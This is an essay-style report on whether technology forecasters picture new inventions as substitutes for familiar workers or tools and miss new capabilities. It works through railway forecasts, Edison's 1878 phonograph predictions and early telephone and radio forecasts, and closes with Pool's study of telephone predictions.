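# Why technology forecasts anticipate substitutes for human tasks and miss new capabilities

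## The claim about technology forecasts and how to test it

Technology forecasting means trying to predict what a new device or method will be able to do, who will use it, and for what. Engineers do it when they write a patent, investors when they buy shares, and governments when they choose what to fund or forbid. An old complaint about forecasters is that they picture a new technology as a substitute for a familiar worker or tool, such as a car as a carriage without a horse, and overlook what it will let people do for the first time.

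In this report, *substitution framing* is the habit of describing a new technology by the worker or tool it will replace. A *new capability* is something that no person or tool could do before at any price, so doing an old task faster or more cheaply does not count.

The complaint matters for how AI models are tested. Developers and governments run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, and many of these tests measure the model against tasks from human jobs. If forecasters reliably overlook capabilities that have no precedent, the people who design the tests may overlook them too. Whether forecasters do so reliably is a historical question, and there is less evidence on it than the many good anecdotes suggest.

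### Rosenberg's statement of the claim

The most careful version of the claim comes from Nathan Rosenberg, an economist of technological change at Stanford University. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), he asked why people fail to foresee the effects of successful inventions, even after engineers have shown that they work. Part of his answer was that a major innovation often amounts to a whole new technological system, which is very hard to picture before it exists. So people thinking about new technologies tend "to view them in terms of the old technologies that they eventually replace".

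Rosenberg's example was the railway. He wrote that in the 1830s and 1840s people thought of railways merely as feeders for the existing canals, useful where the terrain ruled out a canal. He had used the same example two years earlier in a talk at Stanford. According to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*, he said there that contemporaries "time and again" took a new technology for a "mere supplement" to an old one.

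The strong version of the claim is that forecasters regularly expect substitutes for human tasks and miss new capabilities, that even the best-informed people do this, and that the uses they miss turn out to matter most. Rosenberg's other cases fit this version because they include the inventor of radio, a pioneer of the computer and the patent lawyers of the laboratory that held the laser.

The railway example fits less well than it first appears to. On this account, people in the 1830s expected railways to supplement canals, not replace them, and the replacement came later. They underrated a substitution, which doesn't fit the popular version of the complaint, that forecasters see only substitutes.

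Rosenberg called his discussion "anecdotal", said he had deliberately chosen anecdotes about many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century, and made his conclusions conditional on further scrutiny. He discusses the railway in one sentence, citing the economic historian Robert Fogel but naming no forecaster.

### Clarke's table of expected and unexpected inventions

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke instead asked which inventions nobody had foreseen. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he sorted bad forecasts into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the facts but won't draw the conclusion. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, claimed to have proved that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, although other people had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster doesn't allow for a decisive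 fact that is still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemical make-up of the stars, but they later did so by analyzing starlight with a spectroscope.

Clarke ended the chapter with a two-column table, with sixteen entries in each column. *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025), a page of extracts from the book, reprints the table from the 1999 edition. These are seven entries from each column; entries in the same row are not paired.

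| The Unexpected | The Expected |
|---|---|
| X-rays | Automobiles |
| Nuclear energy | Flying machines |
| Photography | Submarines |
| Sound recording | Telephones |
| Transistors | Immortality |
| Lasers | Teleportation |
| Carbon-14 dating | Telepathy |

Everything on the left already existed when Clarke wrote, and as far as he knew, nobody had foreseen any of it very far ahead. The ideas on the right had been around for hundreds or thousands of years. Some had since been achieved, and others were perhaps impossible.

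Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology on the blog The Technium, looked for the method behind the table in *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* but found no data. As far as Kelly knew, Clarke had not searched the literature for the earliest mention of each invention. Kelly thought Clarke had applied a "perplex the ancient" test, which means imagining whether a brilliant inventor of the past, such as Benjamin Franklin or Leonardo da Vinci, would understand the invention or be baffled by it. The chapter does contain that exercise. Clarke supposed that Franklin, Galileo, Leonardo and Archimedes would all understand a helicopter or a diesel engine, but not a television set or a nuclear reactor.

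Kelly then drew up his own list for later inventions, which he admitted was subjective. He thought genetically modified crops would surprise nobody, because they are breeding by another means, but DNA fingerprinting would take a lot of explaining. He guessed that we expect an invention when it has a good analogy to something we can already visualise.

That guess is close to Rosenberg's point, but the test behind it is applied inconsistently, sometimes to an invention's mechanism and sometimes to its basic idea, and never to its uses. Sound recording counts as unexpected, though Leonardo could surely have followed a needle in a groove. Teleportation counts as expected, though nobody can explain how it would work, because Kelly thinks the basic idea is easy to grasp. Clarke lists the telephone as expected, while Rosenberg put it among the inventions whose uses people misjudged, and both can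 be right. Kelly recalls Clarke remarking that anyone could imagine a horseless carriage, and that the hard part was to imagine the parking lots and drive-through services that came once everyone had one.

The larger problem is that Clarke compiled his table in hindsight. He limited the left-hand column, which lists the unexpected, to things that came true, so it omits unforeseen inventions that failed. A single old book that described photography would be enough to move it to the right-hand column, which lists the expected. That column also partly contradicts the claim that forecasters miss new capabilities. It includes immortality, invisibility and telepathy, which people imagined for centuries and which would be new capabilities rather than replacements for a worker or tool.

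The foreword to the 1999 edition contains better evidence than the table does. Clarke wrote there, as Arsov reprints it, that in 1962 he would have believed anyone who told him of a book-sized object that held a whole library. But he would have protested that no imaginable technology could let him find any word in it instantly and display it in scores of typefaces. This fits the complaint about forecasts, since one of the century's more imaginative forecasters would have accepted a substitute for the bookshelf but not the new capability of instant search. The evidence is limited, though, because it is one man's memory of what he would have thought thirty-seven years earlier.

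### Three claims in one

People who repeat the complaint usually run three claims together:

- Forecasters name a *human role* that the technology will replace, meaning a job or task that people already perform, such as taking dictation.
- Forecasters name an *existing tool* that it will replace, meaning a device or system already in use, such as the telegraph.
- Forecasters miss new capabilities.

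Evidence for one version of the claim does not support the others. The railway example concerns a tool, so it doesn't show whether forecasters think in terms of jobs, which is the version that matters most for AI tests built from human work. Substitution framing also cannot explain every missed capability. Rosenberg observed that neither the laser nor electricity was an obvious substitute for anything, and it still took decades to explore their uses.

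The same person can imagine both substitutes and new capabilities. Clarke quotes a passage in which the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon imagined great ships that one man would steer faster than a full crew could drive them, and chariots that would move without animals. These would substitute for sailors and horses. In the same few lines, Bacon also imagined machines that would give people new capabilities, letting them fly or walk on the sea bed.

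### The questions for each case

Four questions keep the claims apart when applied to a particular technology.

1. What did the forecaster expect it to replace: a human role, an existing tool, or nothing?
2. Which use mattered most some decades later?
3. Was that use new?
4. Did anyone name it at the time, and how high did they rank it?

The answer to the second question depends on when the forecast is judged, so a verdict needs to specify a date. British inventors built the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Later it drove textile mills. In the United States before the Civil War, Rosenberg notes, its main use was in transport, and later in the century power companies used it to generate electricity.

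Any use of a technology can seem old or new depending on how broadly it is described. Rail transport, for example, seems old when described as "moving things" and new when described as "moving things by steam on iron rails". A fair test is to describe the result the user wanted without mentioning the machinery, then ask whether a rich government could have bought that result the year before the technology appeared.

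One hypothetical example is enough to define all three verdicts. A chemist develops a paint that changes colour with heat, and a forecaster expects it to replace the thermometers on factory boilers. Thirty years later, hospitals buy most of the paint and use it in bandages that show when a wound is infected.

- If the forecaster never mentioned bandages, that is a *miss*: a use became important and the forecaster did not name it.
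- If the forecaster mentioned bandages in a closing line, as a curiosity, that is a *low ranking*: the forecaster named the use but treated it as minor, and it became a main one.
- If the forecaster also announced that the paint would let doctors see a tumour from across the room, and it never did, that is a *false alarm*: a forecast of a new capability that did not arrive, or did not matter.

The bandage is hardly a new capability, since a nurse could always lift the dressing and look. Failing to predict a product like this shows that the forecaster did not foresee the market, but only a failure to predict something new supports the third claim.

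### The railway, worked through

Some forecasts about railways predate the feeder theory of the 1830s. In February 1812 John Stevens, a steamboat builder from Hoboken, New Jersey, wrote to the commissioners planning a canal between the Hudson River and the Great Lakes and proposed a steam railway instead. When they turned him down, he published the correspondence as *Documents Tending to Prove the Superior Advantages of Rail-Ways and Steam-Carriages* (1812). Stevens expected the railway to replace existing tools. He wrote that it must eventually supersede every other mode of conveyance wherever the country allowed. He estimated that carriage from Lake Erie to Albany would cost fifty cents a ton by rail, or a dollar if doubled to be safe, compared with the commissioners' figure of three dollars by canal.

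If railways are judged in 1890, with freight as their main use, economists disagree about how much they were worth. According to a summary by the economic historian Lance Davis, Fogel calculated that a United States without railways would have reached its income per head of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of that year, a short delay for a technology that historians had thought indispensable. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) found a far larger loss, because cheaper transport also let manufacturers expand in places where they had been producing too little. They estimate that, with the same population, national productivity would have been 5.5% lower without the railways, on top of Fogel's 2.7%. If fewer people had come to the country, the loss would have been 27%, and extra canals would have offset only a small share of it.

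On either estimate, the benefit came from moving goods more cheaply, which is an old task. A use can transform an economy without being new, so the size of the effect does not settle the third question.

In the same pamphlet as his cost tables for timber rails, Stevens also predicted much faster travel. He thought a hundred miles an hour possible, though he guessed that twenty or thirty would be convenient in practice, and he wrote that an army could travel farther in twenty-four hours than it then marched in weeks. This was a new capability, because no government in 1812 could have moved an army that fast at any price.

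Stevens was not quite alone. Oliver Evans, another American builder of steam engines, read the correspondence with delight and offered to make a steam carriage that would run at fifteen miles an hour on level rails, with no payment if it fell short, according to the Illinois State Museum's *Development of Early Transportation Systems in the United States*. Others, such as Robert Livingston, Stevens's brother-in-law and Robert Fulton's partner in the steamboat business, opposed the idea. Livingston objected that wooden rails would not last a week, that the heavy carriages could not stop without a great shock, and that a railway would cost more than a canal. These were doubts about whether railways would work and be profitable, so they resemble Newcomb's doubts about flight more than a failure to foresee uses.

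The standard illustration of the claim therefore shows people giving an old task a low ranking, which is poor evidence that forecasters miss new capabilities. If Rosenberg describes the 1830s correctly, people thought less of railways then than Stevens had twenty years earlier.

### Famous failures and forgotten false alarms

Rosenberg remarked that he could extend his list of failures "almost without limit", but nobody knows how long a list of successes would be. The economist Luc Soete, who replied to him at the same conference, suspected that historians take an interest in certain technologies because their effects were so unexpected. If so, a collection of such cases will show unexpected effects, however common or rare those are among technologies in general. Soete wanted to start from a complete list of the major technologies of the past two centuries, but he saw that this would be awkward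 to draw up, since somebody has to decide what counts as major, and at what date.

Selection also affects how a single case is told, because a historian who wants a failure will quote the forecaster who failed. Rosenberg's account of the video recorder is fairer than most. He says Americans first thought of the recorder as equipment for television stations, but he notes that some American and Japanese developers knew about the much larger home market. The Japanese firms differed in being confident that they could bring the cost down. The fourth question is meant to find people like these developers, who had already named the main use.

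The other mistake is to count misses and ignore false alarms. A forecaster who listed every imaginable new capability would rarely miss one, but the list would be useless because most of it would be false alarms. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who also replied to Rosenberg, denied that past writers had lacked imagination. He pointed out that half a century earlier, people who imagined the future at all had expected space travel to be common by the 1990s, and many had feared governments with total technical control over their subjects. Instead, information and communication became decentralised. Mokyr concluded that "imagination had it mostly wrong". This is a serious objection to the complaint about forecasters, because it suggests that they lacked accuracy rather than ideas, which calls for a different remedy.

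Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once one knows it, distorts the scoring in both directions. It makes past forecasters look foolish, and Rosenberg warned that laughing at them for missing what is obvious today would be "a mistaken conceit". It can also make them look wiser than they were, because a scorer who knows the outcome will supply details that the forecast lacks. Clarke wrote that everything in Bacon's passage had come true, but Bacon's airman beats the air with artificial wings, as a bird does, and aeroplanes do not fly that way. Scorers can guard against this bias by judging the forecaster's original words and giving credit only for a use that a reader at the time could have recognised from the description.

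### What would refute the claim

Individual cases, such as Stevens's foresight or the patent lawyer's lack of it, can't settle a claim about what forecasters usually do. Testing the claim requires a comparison. A researcher could take a set of forecasts compiled before the results were known, pick out the uses that became important, and divide them into new capabilities and old tasks done better. The researcher would then count how often the forecasters missed or underrated each kind. If they failed on six in ten of the new capabilities but only two in ten of the old tasks, the claim would hold. If they failed on six in ten of both, they would be bad at foreseeing uses in general, whether or not those uses were new.

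Other results would damage parts of the claim. If the most important uses of new technologies are mostly old tasks done more cheaply, then forecasters are right to focus on substitutes, and their critics' examples are exceptions. If informed people at the time usually named the new use, then they imagined it but ranked it too low. If forecasters who describe a technology as a substitute miss no more new capabilities than other forecasters, then the framing does not cause the misses. And if old forecasts contain many new capabilities that never arrived, then forecasters were not thinking only of substitutes, even if they missed the capabilities that did arrive.

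## The phonograph as a replacement for the stenographer, 1878

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph, the first machine that could record sound and play it back, in 1877. A person spoke into a mouthpiece, the voice shook a thin plate, and a needle on the plate pressed dents into a sheet of tinfoil around a turning cylinder. When the needle passed over the dents again, the plate shook as before and reproduced the voice.

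Edison forecast the phonograph's uses in *The Phonograph and its Future*, an article in the North American Review of May–June 1878. He ranked dictation first, which was then the work of stenographers, clerks who took down speech in shorthand. The article also mentions music several times. Even so, after recorded music became the main trade within a generation, the phonograph became a stock example of an inventor misjudging his own invention.

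### Shorthand first, then toys

Edison's first plan for recording speech was a substitute for shorthand. In July 1877 he was working on the telephone and wanted to record its messages much as he already recorded telegraph signals. According to the National Park Service's *Origins of Sound Recording*, he planned to receive speech at 100 words a minute and have a copyist play it back slowly and write it down at 25. Patrick Feaster, in *Things Enough for So Many Dolls to Say*, a history of Edison's talking dolls, thinks that Edison imagined no other use at this stage. Yet Edison had already described the general capability. The Thomas A. Edison Papers at Rutgers University quotes him as certain that he could "store up & reproduce automatically at any future time the human voice".

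On 23 November Edison wrote a list of uses that opened with dolls and toy animals. A December technical note by Edison and Charles Batchelor, his chief assistant, has a drawing of an "organ grinder phonograph" to go with the list. So Edison had thought about using the phonograph for amusement for some months before he told the public that it was mainly for letters.

### Five facts and a main use

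In the article Edison said he would keep to the actual and the probable, and leave the merely possible to the newspapers. He began with five things that he regarded as already accomplished:

1. The phonograph could capture any sound and keep it permanently.
2. It could reproduce the sound at will, after any length of time, without the presence or consent of the source.
3. People could send captured sounds through the ordinary channels of trade, as messages or as goods.
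4. They could multiply and preserve the sounds indefinitely, whether or not the source still existed.
5. They could capture sounds without the source knowing.

This list describes new capabilities and mentions no clerks or offices. The second, third and fourth items together come close to describing the record industry, which sells copies of a performance after the performance has ended. The fifth describes secret recording, for which Edison suggested no use.

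Two of the five had not really been accomplished. Edison had not seen a copied record himself and had only heard, from a reliable source, that someone had made one. He also promised 50 to 100 playings from a sheet, but according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, tinfoil recordings deteriorated rapidly after one. He was describing what the principle allowed, which his own machine could not yet do.

Edison called letter-writing and other dictation the "main utility" of the phonograph. A businessman would speak a letter onto a sheet of foil and post it, and his correspondent would play it, so the firm could "dispense with the clerk". Edison expected a clerk to be needed only if the correspondent had no phonograph yet, in Hong Kong for example. The clerk would then listen to the recording and write the letter out.

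### A machine built for letters

Edison wrote that he was designing the standard phonograph with dictation in mind, and the details fit that purpose. It was to be a flat disc machine driven by clockwork. He measured its capacity in words, about 40,000 on a ten-inch square of foil, and wondered whether wider grooves would suit letters better. The user could change a foil sheet in ten or fifteen seconds and would need a special envelope to mail one.

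Edison also judged the phonograph's sound by the needs of dictation. Assistants who had not been in the room listened to recordings of unfamiliar newspaper columns and could repeat them without losing a word. The only loss he noticed was in the quality of the voice, which he called "a non-essential in the practical application of the apparatus". This was reasonable for a business letter but strange for a song. Edison knew this, because further on he conceded that quality was the one obstacle to reproducing the voice of Adelina Patti, the leading opera singer of the day.

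In *Machines, Music, and the Quest for Fidelity* (1995), a history of how Edison's company marketed the phonograph, Emily Thompson concludes that people judged the machine's faithfulness by the job they had in mind for it. She quotes an early listener who, thinking of the singer Adelina Patti and of Gladstone's speeches, called the sound "a burlesque or parody of the human voice".

Edison's decision to rank dictation above music may have done little harm in 1878. The Thomas A. Edison Papers attributes the phonograph's shortcomings more to the tinfoil than to the mechanical design, and foil recorded both letters and songs poorly. Even if Edison had put music first, he would have needed a better recording surface, which others didn't develop until the 1880s.

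### The other uses

Edison then named about a dozen more uses. For each main use, the table lists the worker or tool that already did something similar, and what the use offered that nobody could have bought in 1876.

| Use in the 1878 article | Existing worker or tool | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and dictation | Clerk, stenographer | Little: the letter carries the sender's voice |
| Recorded books | Person reading aloud, printed book | Little |
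| Teaching | Elocution or primary teacher | Little: the pupil can repeat the lesson alone |
| Music | Singer in the room, music teacher, musical box | Hearing a particular singer who is absent |
| Family records | Photograph | Hearing the dead |
| Toys | Dolls with reeds and bellows | A doll that recites whole sentences |
| Clocks that speak | Chiming clock, servant | Little |
| Great men's speeches | Printed speech | Later generations hear the voice |
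| Recorded telephone calls | Scribe, written agreement | An exact record of a distant conversation, in the speakers' voices |

Every row has an entry in the middle column, so the complaint that forecasts focus on substitutes has some basis here. Edison compared family recordings to photographs and said the phonograph would outrank the photograph. But he also clearly saw that it would let people hear the dead, which no existing worker or tool could do.

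He also predicted some new uses that did not catch on. He thought businessmen would find recorded telephone calls so useful that two men in one office would do better to move half a mile apart and negotiate by telephone. Nobody took this up as a way to do business. He also "safely promised" talking dolls for Christmas 1878, but they did not go on sale until April 1890, and they failed. The dolls were only partly new, since Feaster traces dolls that said "mama" and "papa" back to a French patent of 1823–24.

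### The dictation business

The standard disc machine never reached the market. While waiting for it, the managers of the Edison Speaking Phonograph Company were reluctant to sell their cylinder machines, because they expected to have to "call them in and smash them up" once the better one arrived. They licensed showmen instead, according to the Edison Papers. Eighty exhibitors paid $100 each for the right to demonstrate the phonograph, and charged the public 25 cents. By the end of 1878 Edison had netted over $4,000, including $1,000 from exhibition receipts. Machine shops made about 600 tinfoil phonographs that year, according to Recording History's *Edison's Invention of the Phonograph*.

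The company, formed for serious uses, therefore depended on entertainment for its income, which led to a quarrel over toy rights. In January 1878 Edison had assigned those rights to the entrepreneur Oliver Russell, under a contract that excluded anything useful in business. When the dictation machine failed to appear, Feaster writes, the company began to argue that a "toy box" Russell's partner was developing wasn't a toy and so infringed the company's rights.

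Edison then left the phonograph for electric lighting, and little happened for ten years. By 1886, Alexander Graham Bell's laboratory had patented the graphophone, which cut its recordings in wax. Carlene Stephens (2023), in *From Talking Machines to Music Machines*, notes that Bell's group also mainly wanted to record speech for business dictation. Edison responded with his own wax machine for offices. A rival team with its own money at stake had ranked the uses as Edison had, which suggests that the ranking wasn't just his quirk. Perhaps the vocabulary made sound recording seem like a kind of shorthand, since, as Recording History's *Building the American Dictating Machine Industry* points out, "phonography" was already another word for stenography.

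The office machines did badly. Thompson writes that stenographers opposed them, though the machines never worked well enough to threaten anyone's job, and that businessmen had no time to fuss with delicate mechanisms. Sales figures are scarce, partly because dealers leased the machines. MusicBrainz, a volunteer-compiled music database, lists 2,500 to 3,000 machines on rent in May 1890. It is a weak source, but the figure gives some idea of the scale.

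Sellers kept arguing that the phonograph would save on wages. In October 1892 August Sampson, who was promoting the machines in New England, set out the sums in The Phonogram, the phonograph trade's own magazine. He put a typist's wage at $8 a week and a stenographer's at $10 to $12, sometimes $15. By his calculation, a firm could lease two phonographs with batteries and sixty blank cylinders, and pay a typist, for less than the $12 it would pay a stenographer who also typed. Wage savings are easy to put in a sales pitch, but here the firm saved money only if the equipment cost less than the $4 a week difference in wages.

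In 1878 Edison expected letters to be sent as recorded sound, which would eliminate the clerk. By January 1891, writing in The Phonogram, he described letters being spoken into the machine and then typed. He had earlier treated this as an exception for Hong Kong, but it was now the normal procedure. The phonograph had replaced shorthand, but a clerk still had to type the letters.

Dictation eventually became a real business, and Edison's machine survived as the Ediphone and the graphophone as the Dictaphone. Stephens reproduces a 1908 picture of the stenography department at Sears, Roebuck, where about 200 women typed some 10,000 letters a day from recordings. Edison foresaw dictation early but overestimated how large it would be compared with the phonograph's other uses.

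### Nickels and songs

The phonograph's use for music grew out of the failing office trade. One dealer fitted his phonographs with coin slots and ear tubes, so that customers could pay a nickel to hear a popular tune or a comic monologue. Thompson reports that in 1890 the dealer told his fellow dealers that all of his company's profit came from these machines. One machine in Missouri took in $100 in a week, or about 2,000 plays, according to Smithsonian Magazine. By November 1891, an article in The Phonogram reported that the machines were in nearly all the principal hotels and cafes.

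The promoters of dictation resented this. Sampson complained that the phonograph's "marvelous amusement side" had led the public to see it as a wonderful toy, and that businessmen had adopted the same opinion. In the same issue, record companies advertised bands, banjo solos and singers, and a news item reported that twenty-four coin machines in Peoria, Illinois, were losing 25 to 50 plays a day to fake nickels. One promoter had a scheme to send music from the Chicago world's fair to other cities by telephone, but had failed to raise the capital.

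Edison's company first offered the phonograph for sale to the public in 1896. Recording History's *Public Criticism of Recorded Music in the 19th Century* reports that popular music was the largest-selling kind of record from about 1890 to 1915. Grinnell College's *Is the Phonograph a Musical Instrument?* attributes millions of machines between 1900 and 1930 to companies such as Victor and Columbia. That is about a thousand times the 1890 rental figure, though the comparison is rough because the rental figure covers a single month and the later totals cover three decades.

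Selling recorded songs required a different machine from taking dictation. An office needed to record, whereas a household only needed to play songs that the manufacturer could copy cheaply. Emile Berliner, who patented the first of his gramophone inventions in 1887, gave up recording by the user and found a way to stamp many discs from one master. His successors at Victor came to dominate the market.

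Sound quality, the one property Edison had set aside as non-essential in 1878, also became important. Between 1915 and 1925 his company spent heavily on thousands of "tone tests" to prove how good its phonograph sounded. In each test, a singer performed beside a phonograph playing her own recordings, and the audience tried to tell which was which. About 2,500 people attended the one at Carnegie Hall in April 1916.

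### Why this is a low ranking

Historians disagree about how much credit Edison deserves for foreseeing the phonograph's use in music. Stephens writes that neither Edison nor Bell foresaw how their inventions would revolutionise the music business. The Smithsonian Magazine account quotes Edison's prediction that the phonograph would "undoubtedly be liberally devoted to music" and concludes that he was right.

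Edison's 1878 article contains evidence both for and against the claim that he missed the record business. His main musical example is a friend who sings into the machine on a morning call so that the song can delight company in the evening, which is far from Victor's catalogue of opera stars. But he also expected a cabinet that reproduced a singer's voice and words to replace the musical box, and he had said that recordings could be multiplied and sold as goods. A reader in 1878 could have recognised the record business from these predictions, so Edison did not miss it.

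Edison ranked music low among the phonograph's uses. Inventors Digest prints a popular list of ten uses, with music fourth, and attributes it to his article, but he did not number the uses there. The evidence for the ranking is his phrase "main utility" and the design that followed from it. Edison may also have had a commercial motive, since he had already signed away the toy rights, including a toy musical box, and his company had only the serious uses left to sell.

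It is harder to decide whether the phonograph's main use, playing music at home, was a new capability. A rich family in 1876 could hire a singer for the evening, so the phonograph made an old service cheap. The bandleader John Philip Sousa complained in 1906 that the machines were displacing amateur players. To that extent, recorded music was also a substitute. But before the phonograph, no family could buy last year's performance by a singer who had since died or gone to another continent. Edison had listed this ability second among the things he said the phonograph had already achieved.

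Edison's judgment in 1878 is easier to defend than his judgment in 1891, when he still recommended the phonograph for correspondence even though at least one dealer's income already came entirely from coin-operated machines. He added that he was describing what the machine could already do, because "I did my predicting ten years ago".

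## The telephone and the radio, 1876 to the 1920s

Edison compared the phonograph with a clerk. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in March 1876, and the people who first judged it mostly compared it with the telegraph, which already carried messages by wire in Morse code. Guglielmo Marconi, the Italian inventor who turned radio into a business in the 1890s, also compared radio with the telegraph.

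To some extent, forecasters expected the telephone and the radio each to do what the other ended up doing. From 1876 on, newspapers and novelists expected the telephone to bring concerts and news into the home, as radio did in the 1920s. Radio's developers expected it to carry private messages between two points, which was already the telephone's main use.

### The talking telegraph

Bell titled his patent "Improvements in Telegraphy", but its last claim covers a way of sending "vocal or other sounds telegraphically". That claim makes the title weak evidence for Rosenberg, who calls it "glaringly misleading" and takes it as a sign that Bell was as short-sighted as the telegraph companies. Bell borrowed the telegraph's vocabulary, but within two years he had described the telephone's main use. In 1878 he wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company, describing wires that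 ran from houses, shops and factories to a central office, which could connect any two of them. The first exchange that worked this way had opened in New Haven, Connecticut, that January.

The best-known misjudgment came from Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company. Late in 1876 its president, William Orton, turned down the chance to buy all of Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, Western Union then had more than 7,000 offices, 185,000 miles of wire and assets with a book value of $55 million, so the patents would have cost less than a fifth of one percent of that value. Western Union's traffic had grown by more than 300 percent in ten years, to nearly 20 million messages. With the telegraph business growing this fast, Orton may have seen little reason to look for another.

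Popular histories explain the refusal with a scornful remark by Orton and a dismissive report by a company committee. American Heritage gives the remark only as hearsay, and according to Elon University's *1870s*, a timeline of the telephone, some people believe the report is apocryphal. The refusal alone shows that Orton would not pay $100,000, but not which uses he overlooked.

By 1879 Western Union had its own telephone business. It gave that business up to settle a patent suit that Bell's side had brought, and in return Bell promised to keep out of telegraphy. Because of the suit, Western Union was not choosing freely between the two markets, though the decision looks like a worse forecast than the first one because the company had by then seen telephones at work.

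Others were also unimpressed by the telephone. Elisha Gray, who nearly beat Bell to the patent office, wrote to his attorney in 1875 that Bell was spending all his energy on the "talking telegraph", which Gray said had no commercial value at present. The British Post Office turned down Bell's English patent.

In its first decades the telephone was mainly a business tool, and few households had one. In an 1890 report on the plans of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), the New York Times assumed that the lines carried business by day and hoped they would carry music and lectures to eastern cities at night. Bell's own system had nearly 600,000 telephones by 1900 and 5.8 million by 1910.

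The telephone offered a new capability as well as doing an old task. Anyone could already pay a telegraph office to carry a message quickly to another city. The economic historian Alexander Field notes in *Communications* that telegraph messages were traditionally asynchronous, meaning that some time passed between sending and receiving, while the telephone met the demand for an exchange in real time. In 1875, not even a government could have bought a spoken conversation between Boston and New York. People who compared the telephone with the telegraph were paying attention to the old task.

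### Opera and news by wire

Many people made the opposite mistake and expected the telephone to do what radio later did. On 22 March 1876, two weeks after Bell received his patent, the New York Times said that a man could now have the Italian opera, Congress and his favourite preacher "laid on his own house". Thomas H. White's *News and Entertainment by Telephone (1876-1930)* collects dozens of such forecasts. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), every home in the year 2000 has music by telephone line at any hour. In 1890 an AT&T executive conceded that the sound was still poor but hoped to "furnish music on tap" once engineers had improved it. The journalist Arthur Mee predicted in 1898 that entertainment by telephone would "make millions merry who have never been merry before".

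Bell had encouraged the idea of broadcasting by telephone. At the Philadelphia exhibition of June 1876 he impressed the judges by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy, and the first transmission from Boston to New York was "Yankee Doodle" played on an organ. In another stunt that Field mentions, 2,000 people in Providence heard "The Star-Spangled Banner" played in Boston. These one-way performances for an audience probably did as much as any forecaster to suggest broadcasting.

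Companies then tried it. The table is based on White and on Fisher (2008), whose *Cablecasting to the Victorians* examines why one of these services did so much better than the others.

| Service | Opened | Main programme | Price and subscribers | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Théâtrophone, Paris | 1890 | Opera and theatre | 180 francs a year, plus 15 for each use | 1932 |
| Telefon Hirmondó, Budapest | 1893 | News and market prices, with music in the evening | 18 florins a year; 6,000 subscribers within 18 months | 1944 |
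| Electrophone, London | 1895 | Theatre, later also church services | £10 a year in 1896, plus £5 to install; about 2,000 subscribers in 1923 | 1925 |

Tivadar Puskás, an inventor, opened the Telefon Hirmondó, or "Telephone Herald", on 15 February 1893 and died a month later. The daily program began at eight with the overnight telegrams from Europe and America. City news followed, with a list of strangers who had just arrived, then newspaper summaries and the prices of stocks and corn. While parliament sat, the announcers reported on it every ten minutes. Music and readings filled the evening, sometimes from a famous writer's home. The company installed the equipment free and sold advertisements at one florin for twelve seconds. Some subscribers could have a phonograph attached to the receiver to save the news for later, an idea similar to Edison's plan to record telephone calls.

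The prime minister and the whole cabinet subscribed. Still, the service had 6,000 subscribers in a city of nearly 600,000, about one for every hundred residents, though a household could share a line. The company added a radio station in 1925 and ran the telephone service alongside it until 1944.

White and Fisher disagree about why the idea failed elsewhere. White blames weak signals, because engineers had very limited means of amplifying sound until the mid-1910s. Fisher thinks technology had little to do with it. He blames restrictive telegraph laws in Britain and France, hostile city councils in the United States, and the other companies' choice of expensive entertainment over cheap business news. The Budapest service is partial evidence for his view, since it succeeded with 1890s equipment, and an Italian service on the same model lasted in Bologna until 1943. But an American company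 also copied Budapest and failed, so the programme cannot have been enough by itself.

AT&T engineers led by Harold Arnold produced the amplifier by improving the Audion, a vacuum tube that Lee de Forest had invented. The amplifier made concerts by wire practical, but the same kind of tube also made it practical to transmit speech and music by radio, which reached any number of homes without a wire to each. In December 1921 R. W. King, an AT&T engineer, still predicted that telephone lines would soon deliver speeches to audiences of 50 million, most of them sitting in auditoriums. Audiences of roughly that kind did come, but they listened at home, and the long-distance lines carried the programmes between radio stations.

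The forecast that telephones would be used for broadcasting was wrong. Such services existed, but they hardly mattered outside a few cities. Part of what they offered was new, since nobody in 1875 could hear that night's opera at home. The news was less new, because stock tickers already sent prices to many subscribers by telegraph, and the name "telephone newspaper" describes a replacement for an existing tool.

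The same forecasts were correct if they are judged by the capability they predicted and not by the device. By the mid-1920s people could hear opera, politicians and preachers in their living rooms, nearly half a century after the New York Times had described it. Forecasters imagined this capability almost immediately but were wrong about which machine would provide it. This counts against the claim that forecasters cannot imagine what nobody could do before.

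### Pool's study of telephone forecasts

Ithiel de Sola Pool, who directed a research programme on communications policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, systematically collected forecasts about the telephone. His book *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) grew out of work for the telephone's centenary in 1976. Pool gathered 186 predictions made between 1876 and the Second World War and asked in hindsight which were good, which went wrong, and why. Journalists, historians, sociologists and the people who built the telephone system supplied some of the material.

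Book and Frontani (2002), who reused Pool's method in *Forecasting the Internet*, describe how he sorted the predictions into four types:

- The telephone will be used in a certain way.
- It will be used in a certain way, and society will change as a result.
- Society will change once the telephone is in wide use.
- Anything else.

Book and Frontani do not report what share of the 186 predictions came true overall. They refused to grade their own 244 predictions about the internet because most were too vague to measure. Many telephone forecasts have the same defect, and Pool warned that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". According to Elon University's list of the effects that Pool recorded, people expected the telephone to further democracy, relieve loneliness, foster world peace, help criminals, let people move out of the cities and spoil the art of writing. A scorer can check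 whether the postal service lost business, another item on the list, but can hardly check whether the telephone made a country more democratic.

Pool thought the difference between good and bad forecasters was somewhat elusive, but he found that the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and the market together. Most predictions contained little market analysis. Journalists and reformers, for example, hoped that telephones would defeat crime, but neither the telephone's developers nor experts in law enforcement shared that hope.

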